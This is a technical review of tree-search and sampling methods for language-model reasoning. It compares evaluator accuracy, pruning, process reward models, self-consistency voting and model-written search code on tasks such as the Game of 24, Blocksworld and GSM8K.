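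Sharon also finds that the choice of search tends to depend on the length of the solution. For short problems like the Game of 24, programs compare many alternatives at each level before going deeper. For longer ones, such as crosswords, Blocksworld and programming, they usually follow one path to the end before comparing it with others. Levin tree search can do either. It expands the state with the lowest ratio of depth to the probability the model gave its path. A state at depth 2 with a probability of 0.5 scores 4, and one at depth 3 with a probability of 0.9 scores 3.3, so the search expands the deeper state first. This ranking needs no separate evaluator calls, but it relies on the model's probabilities to indicate which paths lead to a solution.

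### Why no heuristic comes with a guarantee

Some older search algorithms, of which A* is the best known, can discard states without risking the best solution. For each state, A* adds the cost of the path so far, *g*, to an estimate of the remaining cost, *h*, and expands the state with the lowest sum. An *h* that never overestimates is called admissible. With an admissible *h*, the first complete solution that A* selects has the lowest cost, because every other unexplored path has a sum at least as high and its true cost can't be lower than that sum.

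An admissible estimate has to come from the rules of the problem. In Blocksworld, each move shifts one block, so if two blocks still have to go on top of particular other blocks, at least two moves remain. That estimate may be too low, because other blocks may be in the way, but it can't be too high.

Sharon compared twelve implementations from nine works, including those of Yao, Xie, Hao and Zhou and their colleagues, and none has an estimate of this kind. Those that estimate the promise of a state use a model to do it. The model's estimate reflects patterns in its training data, so the rules of the problem don't limit how wrong it can be. The estimate is also usually a chance of success, not a distance. One standard conversion turns a chance *p* into a distance of 1/p − 1. If the evaluator gives a 10% chance to a state that is one move from a solution, the converted distance is 9, and A*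 could pass over the shortest solution and return a longer one.

RAP comes fairly close in Blocksworld, because counting the goal conditions already met is simple arithmetic. But the program counts them in an arrangement of blocks that the model has predicted, and the reward also includes the model's own probabilities. Two later systems, ToolChain* and Q*, run A* itself over a model's reasoning steps. They estimate *h* with learned or generated values, so they lose A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution.

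Several of these systems check the final answer by exact computation, such as evaluating an expression or running a program. This can stop a search from returning a wrong answer, but it can't show that a pruned branch could not have led to a correct one. Sharon suggests combining a model's estimates with exact lower bounds in structured problems such as planning. Creative writing has no such bounds, because "distance to a good story" has no agreed meaning.

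### Branching by named choices

Most of these systems get their branches from random sampling, which often produces the same idea in different words. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), the program instead branches over a fixed list of named actions. The main example task is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics. Each action pairs a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans, with a rhetorical structure, such as giving an example.

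At each step, a controller (another model call) picks several actions. For each one, the program inserts a line of guidance and an opening phrase into the model's reply, and the generator continues from there. For the action above, the guidance is about examining case studies and the opening phrase is "For example". An evaluator then scores the results, and the program keeps the best, as in beam search.

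To test the branching alone, Bamberger and colleagues had each method write eight responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts, then counted how many were meaningfully different. At a temperature of 1.0, a tree that relied on sampling produced 2.78 distinct responses on average. Listing the actions in its prompt raised this to 3.29, and inserting them into the replies raised it to 4.94. Inserting the actions at a temperature of 0.5 still produced more variety (4.24) than sampling alone did at 1.0. The experiment didn't test pruning, because the trees were only one step deep and the program returned all eight responses.

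Because every branch is labeled with its actions, Bamberger and colleagues could study which actions were associated with good arguments. They generated 5,000 arguments on each of five topics, had language models compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to give each argument a quality score. They then tried to predict the scores of held-out arguments. For the plastics topic, length alone explained 48% of the variation in scores. Adding which actions appeared raised this to 70%, and adding their positions and order raised it to 76%.

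The predictions also helped find strong new arguments. With 100 possible actions at each of three steps, the search had tried only a small fraction of the million possible sequences. Arguments generated from untried sequences with high predicted scores beat randomly chosen arguments of similar length in 79% of comparisons, and beat the top 5% of the original arguments in 68%. A language model judged these comparisons too, but in a separate study with 288 people, it agreed with the majority preference 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

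How much order helped depended on how the model wrote the final argument. The 76% comes from a version in which the model had to keep its three steps almost word for word. When it could reorganize them freely, order added almost nothing on the plastics topic (61.4% compared with 61.3%). The held-back arguments also came from the same trees as the rest and often shared steps with them, which makes prediction easier.

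An action's name is in one respect a better record than a thought, because it records what the program inserted at that point. A judge model rated the steps as following the prescribed structure 99.7% of the time and the prescribed subtopic 87.8% of the time. The second figure fell to 49.8% with vaguer subtopics, so the text may not be about the subject named in the log. The inserted guidance also appears in the reply, written in the first person under the heading "internal reasoning", so a reader who saw only the reply would take this template text for the model's own thinking.

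The names also don't show why the controller chose an action or whether the action improved the argument. The controller chooses each action based on the steps before it, so an action may be associated with high scores only because the controller tends to pick it when an argument is already going well. Bamberger and colleagues propose assigning actions at random to separate these possibilities.

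## 2024: how accurate the scoring must be for pruning to help

Pruning saves work, but it helps only if the evaluator rarely drops every state that leads to a solution. Suppose a tree has *d* levels and only one path through it is good. If the evaluator keeps the good state with probability *r* at each level, the path survives to the end with probability

r × r × … × r = rᵈ

With *r* = 0.9, a path's chance of surviving is 0.73 over three levels, as in the Game of 24, but only 0.35 over ten. The value of *r* would have to be about 0.99 for a ten-level path to survive nine times in ten.

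The calculation assumes that the generator always writes the good step. If it does so only with probability *g*, the chance of keeping the good path falls to (g × r)ᵈ, which is 0.12 for ten levels when both are 0.9. The other assumptions are pessimistic, because many problems have several good paths, some searches return to states they passed over, and errors at different levels may be correlated. For example, an evaluator that makes no errors on 90% of problems and always prunes the good path on the rest keeps that path 90% of the time at any depth.

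A wider beam raises *r* without making any single judgement better, so an evaluator that is nearly useless with a narrow beam can be adequate with a wide one. Suppose one of ten candidates is good, and the evaluator independently ranks each bad one above it with probability 0.2. With a beam width of 1, the good state survives only if it outranks all nine bad ones, so *r* is 13% (0.8⁹). With a width of 5, it survives if at most four outrank it, so *r* is 98%, and the path survives ten levels 82% of the time.

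However, the gain depends on keeping the pool at ten candidates. If the program expands five states and gets ten candidates from each, the pool grows to 50. If only one of those is good, about ten of the others score higher on average, so a beam of five usually drops it.

### Simulated evaluators

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested the effect of accuracy directly. Their generator was CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code. It turned questions into SQL database queries, using two benchmarks called Spider and Bird, and solved GSM8K word problems by writing short Python programs. They compared three ways of using an evaluator:

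- **Re-ranking.** The model writes five complete programs, and the system returns the one with the highest score.
- **Iterative correction.** The model rewrites its program for up to ten rounds, guided by the scores.
- **Tree search.** The system takes the best partial program so far, adds one SQL clause or line of Python, and has the model complete the result several times. The new step gets the highest score that any of its completions received.

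In the simulation, a program with access to the correct answers computed each candidate's true score, between 0 and 1. It returned that score with probability τ and 1 minus the score otherwise. At τ = 0.8 and below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods on all three benchmarks. At 0.9, its results rose sharply and it began to outperform them. With a perfect evaluator, tree search beat re-ranking by 76.2% to 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% to 27.0% on Bird. On GSM8K the figures were 73.0% and 64.1%, but tree search was tested on only 100 of the 500 questions. Only the Spider difference was statistically significant.

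Part of this sensitivity probably comes from taking the highest score among several completions. If a step is wrong and all five of its completions have a true score of 0, the chance that at least one receives a score of 1 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, when τ = 0.8. When τ = 0.9, it is still 41%. Chen and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search committed to it and hardly explored anything else. The 90% threshold is therefore specific to this design, and a search that keeps several states at each level might work with less accurate scoring.

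Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, re-ranking took 17 seconds per question and tree search took 296. Most of the extra time was spent completing the partial programs. Scoring them unfinished would have been faster, but the models struggled to do this in a preliminary test. Yao and colleagues' method requires the model to judge partial solutions in this way at every step.

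### How accurate the real evaluators were

Chen and colleagues then tested actual models by giving them pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right one got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
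| CodeLlama-13B, with execution results | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In the last two rows, the system ran each program first, gave a score of 0 to any that crashed, and showed the evaluator the output of the others. This made a large difference for SQL. The researchers had examined 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B misjudged, and in half of them it had preferred a query that would not run.

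Even with execution results, tree search did not reliably beat re-ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo had just reached the 90% threshold on Spider, yet re-ranking scored 67.0% and tree search 66.0%. With a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, the best evaluator in the full SQL tests, re-ranking scored 70.3% and tree search 67.5%. In 28 Spider cases, re-ranking found the right query and tree search did not. Wrong scores caused 17 of these failures, and in the other 11 the search stopped before finding a correct query.

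GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K was the only evaluator clearly above the threshold, but it was too expensive to use in a search. The study therefore shows that the evaluators used in the searches were too weak, but not whether a real evaluator with 94% accuracy would have been good enough. The accuracies come from models released in 2023 and are a poor guide to current ones. The simulated threshold doesn't depend on any particular evaluator, though it could change with a different generator or search.

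### Whether the generator or the evaluator matters more

*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* tested open models of several sizes in both roles, on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves. In Knights and Knaves, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. The tree for this puzzle had three levels, one for each character. The table gives the average share of final answers that were correct, with a dash for combinations the study didn't report.

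| Generator | Evaluator | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None (chain of thought) | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| 8 billion | 2 billion | 0.2% | – |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 70 billion | None (chain of thought) | 10.4% | 40.4% |
| 70 billion | 2 billion | 10.8% | – |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 33.4% | 52.0% |
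| 70 billion | 70 billion | 33.8% | 52.0% |

With the largest evaluator, switching from the small generator to the large one multiplied success in the Game of 24 by 18. Switching from the 8-billion to the 70-billion evaluator added less than one point. The study concluded that models of different sizes are about equally good evaluators, and recommended pairing a large generator with a small evaluator. But the 2-billion evaluator cut the large generator's success to a third, so the conclusion holds only for evaluators above some minimum ability.

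Some of the generator's advantage comes from writing out the final answer rather than from finding good moves. At the end of a Game of 24 search, the model has to combine three equations into one, and the smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. Doing this step with a few lines of code would probably narrow the gap.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because the evaluator's accuracy mattered in both. When *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* used simulated evaluators, success rose with the evaluators' accuracy for every generator and both puzzles. On Knights and Knaves, trees with these evaluators beat chains of thought only when the accuracy was high. The question is whether a larger model judges more accurately.

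Here the results do differ. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo to be 9.5 to 22 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompts may explain much of the disagreement between the results. Chen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge a whole program in a single token, "Yes" or "No", whereas the Game of 24 evaluators could first write out some combinations of the remaining numbers. A small model can try combinations of two or three numbers. The Game of 24 search also required less of the evaluator because it kept five states per level and used ordinary code to remove obviously invalid moves before evaluation.

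The studies also compared trees with different baselines. Chen and colleagues used re-ranking with the same evaluator. The other study used single chains of thought, which are easier to beat, so its rise from 10% to 34% doesn't show that the tree would have beaten re-ranking. Chen and colleagues tested only one generator, so they could not have found that the generator matters more, a limitation they acknowledge.

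The accuracy a search needs from its evaluator also depends on the generator. A weak generator supplies fewer good states and more bad ones that might score well by mistake. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of good states and 10% of bad ones. If half the candidates are good, 90% of the states it approves are good, but if only one in ten is good, that share falls to 50%. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) derives a more general version of this result.

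### Models that check their own answers

Final answers are usually easier to judge than partial ones, because judging a partial answer requires predicting how it will turn out. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could judge final answers. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate call to GPT-4 either accepted it or wrote a criticism for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this loop with one in which ordinary code checked the solutions and was always right.

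The tasks included the 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its actions and conditions renamed, so that the model can't rely on familiar words.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Code says only "wrong" | Code checks 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
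| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, often because it had invented connections between points. Such errors made the self-checking loop discard correct answers and replace them with worse ones.

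In the Game of 24, GPT-4 judged finished equations correctly 87% of the time, accepting 10.4% of wrong equations and rejecting 20.7% of correct ones. But only about 5 in 100 of its direct answers were correct. If the same error rates applied to those answers, it would accept 4 of the 5 correct ones and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most accepted answers would be wrong. The loop's criticisms also tended to suggest incorrect solutions.

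With the exact checker, telling GPT-4 what was wrong made little difference except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. In the Game of 24, reporting the value of the failed expression raised success from 36% to 38%. GPT-4 reached 42% after 25 attempts when it was just asked the original question again, with no record of earlier failures. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from making enough guesses and checking them reliably.

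An evaluator's verdict can contradict its written reasoning. When GPT-4 had to calculate the value of equations that equal 24 before judging them, it got 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% correct. So in some cases it wrote the right value and still rejected the equation.

These experiments did not use tree search. If a tree search had an exact check of the final answers, the evaluator's job would be easier because it would only need to keep at least one good path. In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks with very accurate scoring or a reliable final check, such as running a program's tests. They describe search as fragile for questions that rely on retrieved documents, where a system can only partly verify the answer.

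### Scoring branches from internal activations

The earlier evaluators all judged text by generating more text, even if only a "Yes". *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) instead took scores from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Its classifier multiplies each activation at the last token of a branch by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Wang and Xu trained it on replies to GSM8K problems, to distinguish those with step-by-step reasoning from those with only an answer.

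The search has three levels. At each level, the model writes ten continuations of a state, each at most 20 tokens long, and the program keeps the three with the highest scores. The model then completes the remaining branches. The program adds up the scores of the branches that end in the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

On GSM8K, Mistral-7b scored 38.2% with this method and 33.8% with a prompted tree of thoughts. Two smaller models also scored higher with this method, Gemma2-2b by 20.6% to 18.7% and Phi-1.5 by 37.4% to 29.6%. The gains can't be attributed to the classifier alone, because the two methods also generated branches and chose final answers differently.

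It is also unclear how much the classifier detects correctness. Wang and Xu found that it scored correct chains higher on average than incorrect ones, so it detects something relevant. But they trained it to recognise step-by-step reasoning, which may account for much of the gain. These models often skip the steps when given only a question, and adding "Let's think step by step" alone raised Mistral-7b's accuracy from 11.9% to 26.2%. A classifier that favours branches with written steps could produce a similar benefit without distinguishing sound steps from faulty ones.

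This score comes from inside the network, but like the score from any other trained scorer, it doesn't show what was wrong with a pruned branch.

### Trained step scorers on long solutions

Competition mathematics is a harder test for pruning because solutions can run to dozens of steps. Researchers have mostly used process reward models for this, which are trained to score partial solutions. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested one on 23 sets of problems, paired with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model it was designed for.

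The simplest method had the highest average accuracy, 72.7%. The model wrote eight complete solutions, and the system returned the one whose last step scored highest. The best beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences are too small to be reliable, but both searches generated considerably more text without improving accuracy. A search that always expanded the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0%.

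Cinquin and colleagues traced the problem to the early scores. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the scorer's training data. Pruning a tree requires using the early scores, while re-ranking can use the later, more reliable ones. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of complete solutions, which may be why it ranked best among the tree-search methods. Even these scores were far from perfect. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so perfect scores would have identified a correct solution for all of those problems.

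Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search with a trained scorer can beat ordinary sampling when each produces few solutions but do worse when each produces many. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of ordinary sampling when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On the harder MATH problems, it was nearly 30 points behind, although the search wrote eight candidates at every step for each path it kept.

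This measure favours sampling, because independent solutions vary more than branches that share their early steps. A user would also still have to identify the correct solution. But Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches that used another type of trained scorer, which predicts the final outcome. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the generator had written at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, and the scorer had pruned every such partial solution. They identified these partial solutions by completing each one 4 or 16 times and checking whether any completion was right, so some may have succeeded by luck.

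Wider beams reduced these failures, but even a width of 16 left a large gap between the scorer and perfect selection. Generating more candidates for a beam of fixed width didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Pruning partly at random, as in guided beam search, increased the share of pruning decisions that kept a workable state by 1.6 to 11.8 points, with the largest gains on problems of a difficulty the scorer hadn't seen in training.

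Joo and Klabjan offer an explanation for why more candidates can hurt. Each extra candidate may be the good state that the search needs, but it may also be a bad state that the scorer happens to overrate. For a beam of width 1, they prove a version of the survival calculation in which the risk can differ at each level:

chance of staying on a good path ≤ average of (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × … × (1 − δ_d)

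Here δ is a lower bound on the chance of losing the good path at a given level, either because the generator produces no good continuation or because the scorer ranks a bad one higher. For the scorer to lose the good path in a wider beam, at least as many bad states as the beam has places must outrank every good one. This makes failure less likely at each level, but the risk still accumulates with depth.

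The proof assumes that scoring errors are independent, but similar partial solutions tend to get similar errors, so near copies of one overrated idea can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore changed the pruning rule to subtract a penalty when the kept states resemble each other. The table compares the rules on 500 MATH problems, using two small generators and a budget of 64 solutions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Phi-3.5-mini |
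|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 complete solutions | 76.8% | 65.8% |
| Beam search, highest scores | 76.6% | 66.4% |
| Beam search with similarity penalty | 78.8% | 70.2% |

Ordinary beam search was again roughly level with choosing among complete solutions, slightly behind with one generator and slightly ahead with the other. The new rule beat both methods without any change to the generator or scorer. It was also less sensitive to scoring errors. In a test on only 100 problems, adding moderate random noise to the scores reduced ordinary beam search's accuracy by 12.7% and the new version's by 1.4%. A search can therefore make up for some of its scorer's mistakes by keeping different kinds of solution under consideration.

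The same effect makes the scores in a search log misleading. Suppose ten states are equally promising and should each score 0.5, but the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.65, and the program keeps that state. A surviving path tends to have high scores at every level partly because the search kept states that the scorer had overrated, so those scores overstate how good its steps are.

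## 2024: trees compared with repeated sampling and with ordinary code

Tree-of-thought makes dozens of model calls per problem, and extra attempts tend to raise accuracy even without a tree, so beating a single chain of thought doesn't show that the search helped. A fairer baseline is the best simple method with the same budget, usually a majority vote over many chains. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven prompting strategies, including tree-of-thought, on this basis.

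### What counts as an equal budget

They consider three measures: the number of calls, the total number of prompt and generated tokens, and the price. The choice can reverse a comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tree makes 30 calls, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token reply. The alternative is 30 chains of 200 tokens, all sampled from one 500-token prompt that the provider charges for only once. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the budgets are:

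| Measure | Tree | 30 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 30 | 30 |
| Generated tokens | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| All tokens | 31,500 | 6,500 |
| Price | $0.99 | $0.38 |

The tree looks four times cheaper if one counts generated tokens, but it costs 2.6 times as much money.

To demonstrate the problem, Wang and colleagues designed a strategy to get four solutions from each call. On MATH problems it seemed to beat self-consistency when they counted calls, but it never did when they counted tokens. They recommend total tokens as the best single measure, though it leaves out waiting time. A program can run all of self-consistency's chains at once, but each level of a tree has to wait for the level above.

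Testing at only one budget can also mislead. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila and Maurya (2026) ran two tree methods with budgets from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One method, which merges branches with similar meanings, reached candidate solutions efficiently. But the merging discarded so many paths that the method could run out of states to expand, and a larger budget then made no difference.

With up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, self-consistency generally beat two more elaborate strategies on four of Wang and colleagues' five question sets and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. One was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. With six copies, the first six calls are the same as self-consistency. After that, accuracy rose more slowly than when self-consistency sampled fresh chains, and the answers became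 less varied with each round, perhaps because reading each other's answers led the copies to the same mistakes.

### When a majority vote finds the right answer

Independent chains avoid that problem, but voting has a limit of its own. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain independently has a probability *p* of being right. For an odd number of chains, *n*, the vote is right with probability

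Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where *k* is the number of correct chains and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* they are. The table shows what happens on either side of 50%.

| Chains | Vote is right if *p* = 0.6 | Vote is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the number of chains grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more sampling makes the vote more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time, the vote will usually be right when its wrong answers vary widely, but not when 45% of its chains agree on the same wrong answer.

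A benchmark average hides this. Suppose *p* is 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on another 30. One chain per question gets 54% right on average, while a very large vote gets close to 70%. The average rises smoothly even as the system becomes more reliably wrong on the other 30. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they selected questions on which the correct answer was not the majority answer. Accuracy on those questions fell as they added samples.

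### The Game of 24 again

In the Game of 24, GPT-4's chains are rarely correct, so a vote among them includes few correct answers. Wang and colleagues reran the tree search on the same 100 puzzles, using a beam width of 5 unless otherwise noted in the table. The columns give the share of games in which the top answer was right, the share in which any answer was right, and the average share of right answers.

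| Method | Top answer | Any answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tree | 74% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4 tree, *b* = 3 | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4 tree, *b* = 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4 tree, one verdict per state | 73% | 75% | 35% |
| GPT-4 generates, GPT-3.5 evaluates | 68% | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 generates, GPT-4 evaluates | 30% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-4 generates, random evaluator | 0% | 4% | 1% |
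| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 tree | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% | 3% |

With GPT-4, the tree clearly beat the chains. Wang and colleagues report that this held at equal budgets too, because the other strategies stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, the result depends on the scoring. If each method has to commit to one answer, as self-consistency does, the tree leads 25% to 4%. If a game counts as solved when any of the hundred chains is right, the chains lead 46% to 35%. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that self-consistency beat the tree by a wide margin is true only under the second rule. Code that picks out the correct equations would make 46% achievable in practice, but that would be sampling with an exact checker rather than a vote.

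The last column also helps clarify what Yao and colleagues' original 74% measured. Averaging over all the tree's answers gives only 40% here, so the 74% was probably the share of games with a correct top answer or with any correct answer.

The search depends heavily on the evaluator's scores. When GPT-4 proposed the moves but the program chose at random which states to keep, the search found a solution in only 4 games. A decent evaluator does almost as well as a strong one, though. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the search solved 76 of 100 games, counting any correct answer, at a cost of $159.87. With GPT-3.5, it solved 72 for $33.53. Yao's repeat run of the original system differed from the first by five games, so the four-game difference could be luck. A weaker generator reduced the total much more, to 38 games.

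Other ways of using more compute also helped little. A beam width of 3 did at least as well as 5, and asking for three verdicts per state instead of one solved only one more game. Wang and colleagues call the loss from using one verdict significant, which fits the average column better than the other two columns.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

Wang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 judges answers to other kinds of problem by having it mark answers to five sets of questions with a single word, yes or no. TheoremQA contains university-level mathematics, and CSQA tests common sense. The last column can be calculated from the other three and gives the score of a judge that always answers yes.

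| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Verdicts correct | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 55% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | 67% |
| CSQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4 recognised only 2.9% of its wrong answers. Its verdicts were right about two thirds of the time because about two thirds of the answers were right. Its 93.7% accuracy in judging GSM8K answers likewise reflects the share that were right. The two harder mathematics sets were the only ones where GPT-4 did clearly better than it would have by approving every answer.

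GPT-4 was judging finished answers here, so these results don't directly measure how well it would score partial ones. The one-word format may also have lowered its accuracy, although letting it reason first barely helped in a smaller test. On 160 answers, half of them wrong, its accuracy rose from 78.75% to 79.375%, a difference of one answer. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote in self-consistency by the model's confidence in that answer. This beat plain voting on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on the other three sets.

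### Soundness, completeness and model-written code

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) object to calling the model during the search. They base their argument on soundness and completeness. A search algorithm is sound if every solution it returns is valid, and complete if it always finds a solution when one exists. Breadth-first search is sound and complete on a finite problem if it receives all the legal moves and no illegal ones, recognises solutions correctly and prunes nothing that could lead to a solution.

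Tree-of-thought prompting gives up both soundness and completeness. The model can propose an illegal move, as GPT-4 did when it added three 1s in a single step. It can also leave out legal moves, and the beam then discards more states. Katz and colleagues point out that designers often give up completeness knowingly, to save model calls, but can lose soundness without intending to. Restoring soundness requires a reliable way to check moves. They argue that if such a checker exists, it may as well generate the moves too, and that the model is best used to write it.

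In their method, the model writes two short Python functions. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that is one move away. Given 4 and 6, for example, it should return 10, 2, −2, 24, 2/3 and 3/2. The goal test takes a state and returns whether it is a solution. A person checks the code and sends any errors back to the model, and then an ordinary search algorithm uses the two functions without calling the model again.

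| Game of 24 | Tree-of-thought prompting | Model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 100 | 1,362 |
| Solved | 74% | All but one |
| Calls to GPT-4 | About 100 per puzzle | 2.2 in total, on average |

The search took between 1.9 and 6.8 seconds for the entire set, depending on which of five versions of the code ran. That is about as long as one GPT-4 reply took. The search can be this fast because each puzzle has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states.

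Katz and colleagues describe the remaining puzzle as unsolvable and report a 100% success rate. However, 4 Numbers' *How many different situations are there?*, a page on the site the puzzles came from, counts exactly 1,362 solvable hands. Rounding is one possible cause of the discrepancy. Three of the five goal tests require a result of exactly 24, and computers store fractions such as 8/3 only approximately. The solution to 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which a computer can evaluate as slightly less than 24. But the other two goal tests allow for small errors and reportedly gave the same result, so rounding can't be the whole explanation.

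The printed code also shows why someone has to check it. One first draft removed used numbers by value instead of by position, so adding 1 and 4 from 1, 1, 4 and 6 would have removed both 1s and left only 5 and 6. The person supervising instead complained about the order of subtraction and division, which the draft already handled. The model's rewrite happened to fix the removal error as well.

Another version never produces negative numbers, so its successor function is technically incomplete. This does no harm, because any solution that passes through a negative number can be rearranged to avoid it. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) similarly concludes that soundness is important but completeness isn't always necessary in model-written programs for standard planning problems.

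Katz and colleagues' code also solved all 502 Blocksworld problems, in under ten seconds. They estimated that calling GPT-4 at every step of the same search would take about 14 days and cost over $1,000. The code solved all 20 crosswords too, but that result is much weaker because the code didn't have to come up with possible answers, which is most of the difficulty of a crossword. Katz and colleagues supplied ten for each clue, always including the correct one. In the printed example, the list for the first clue contains AGEND, the word that GPT-4's evaluator had wrongly rejected in the original experiments.

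For the problems it solves, the code leaves a more reliable record than a tree of thoughts. If the functions are correct, every step on the path is a legal move and the search reached the answer that way, so no separate explanation could differ from the process. The model's reasoning remains hidden, but it affects the answers only through code that anyone can read and test.

### Replacing the supervisor with tests

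Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, removed the need for a person to correct the code. Their system, AutoToS, runs tests on the functions and sends each failure back to the model, with a request to think through the mistake and fix it.

1. The goal test has to accept known solutions and reject other states. In the Game of 24, it must accept a lone 24 but reject 24 and 1, because a number is left over.
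2. The system runs a search on a few sample problems. It checks that the functions finish within a second, that they don't alter the state they receive, and that each move passes a simple test. In the Game of 24, a move must leave exactly one number fewer, which catches the error with the two 1s.
3. The successor function has to produce a list of known legal moves.

The table gives average accuracy for a large and a small model, before any feedback and after all three steps. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, and PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles.

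| Problem | GPT-4o, first draft | GPT-4o, final | Calls | GPT-4o-mini, first draft | GPT-4o-mini, final | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 100% | 3.4 | 26% | 100% | 8.8 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 83% | 10.0 |
| Crosswords | 40% | 100% | 5.8 | 40% | 100% | 9.6 |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 2.2 | 0% | 97% | 6.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 49% | 100% | 4.8 |

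Each call count covers a whole type of problem, so even ten calls is negligible next to the hundred a tree uses on each puzzle. The final averages probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because they seem to include only the attempts that passed the last tests. GPT-4o's best of five attempts reached 100% on every problem type.

Someone still has to write the tests, or check tests that a model has written. Passing them doesn't prove the code correct, so the search is guaranteed to be sound and complete only if the functions are also right in cases that nobody tested. Cao and colleagues therefore validate each solution separately. They also left out large problems that would need a heuristic to guide the search, and covered only problems where the whole state is visible and each move has one definite result.

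### Tasks that code can't judge

One objection to Katz and colleagues is that many tasks have no goal test that can be written as code. In the creative writing task, for example, code can check that each paragraph ends with the required sentence, but not that the passage is coherent. Sharon notes that some descriptions of tree-of-thought prompting conflate estimating how promising a state is with testing whether it meets the goal. The two are hard to separate in creative writing, because the model's votes both guide the search and choose the final passage.

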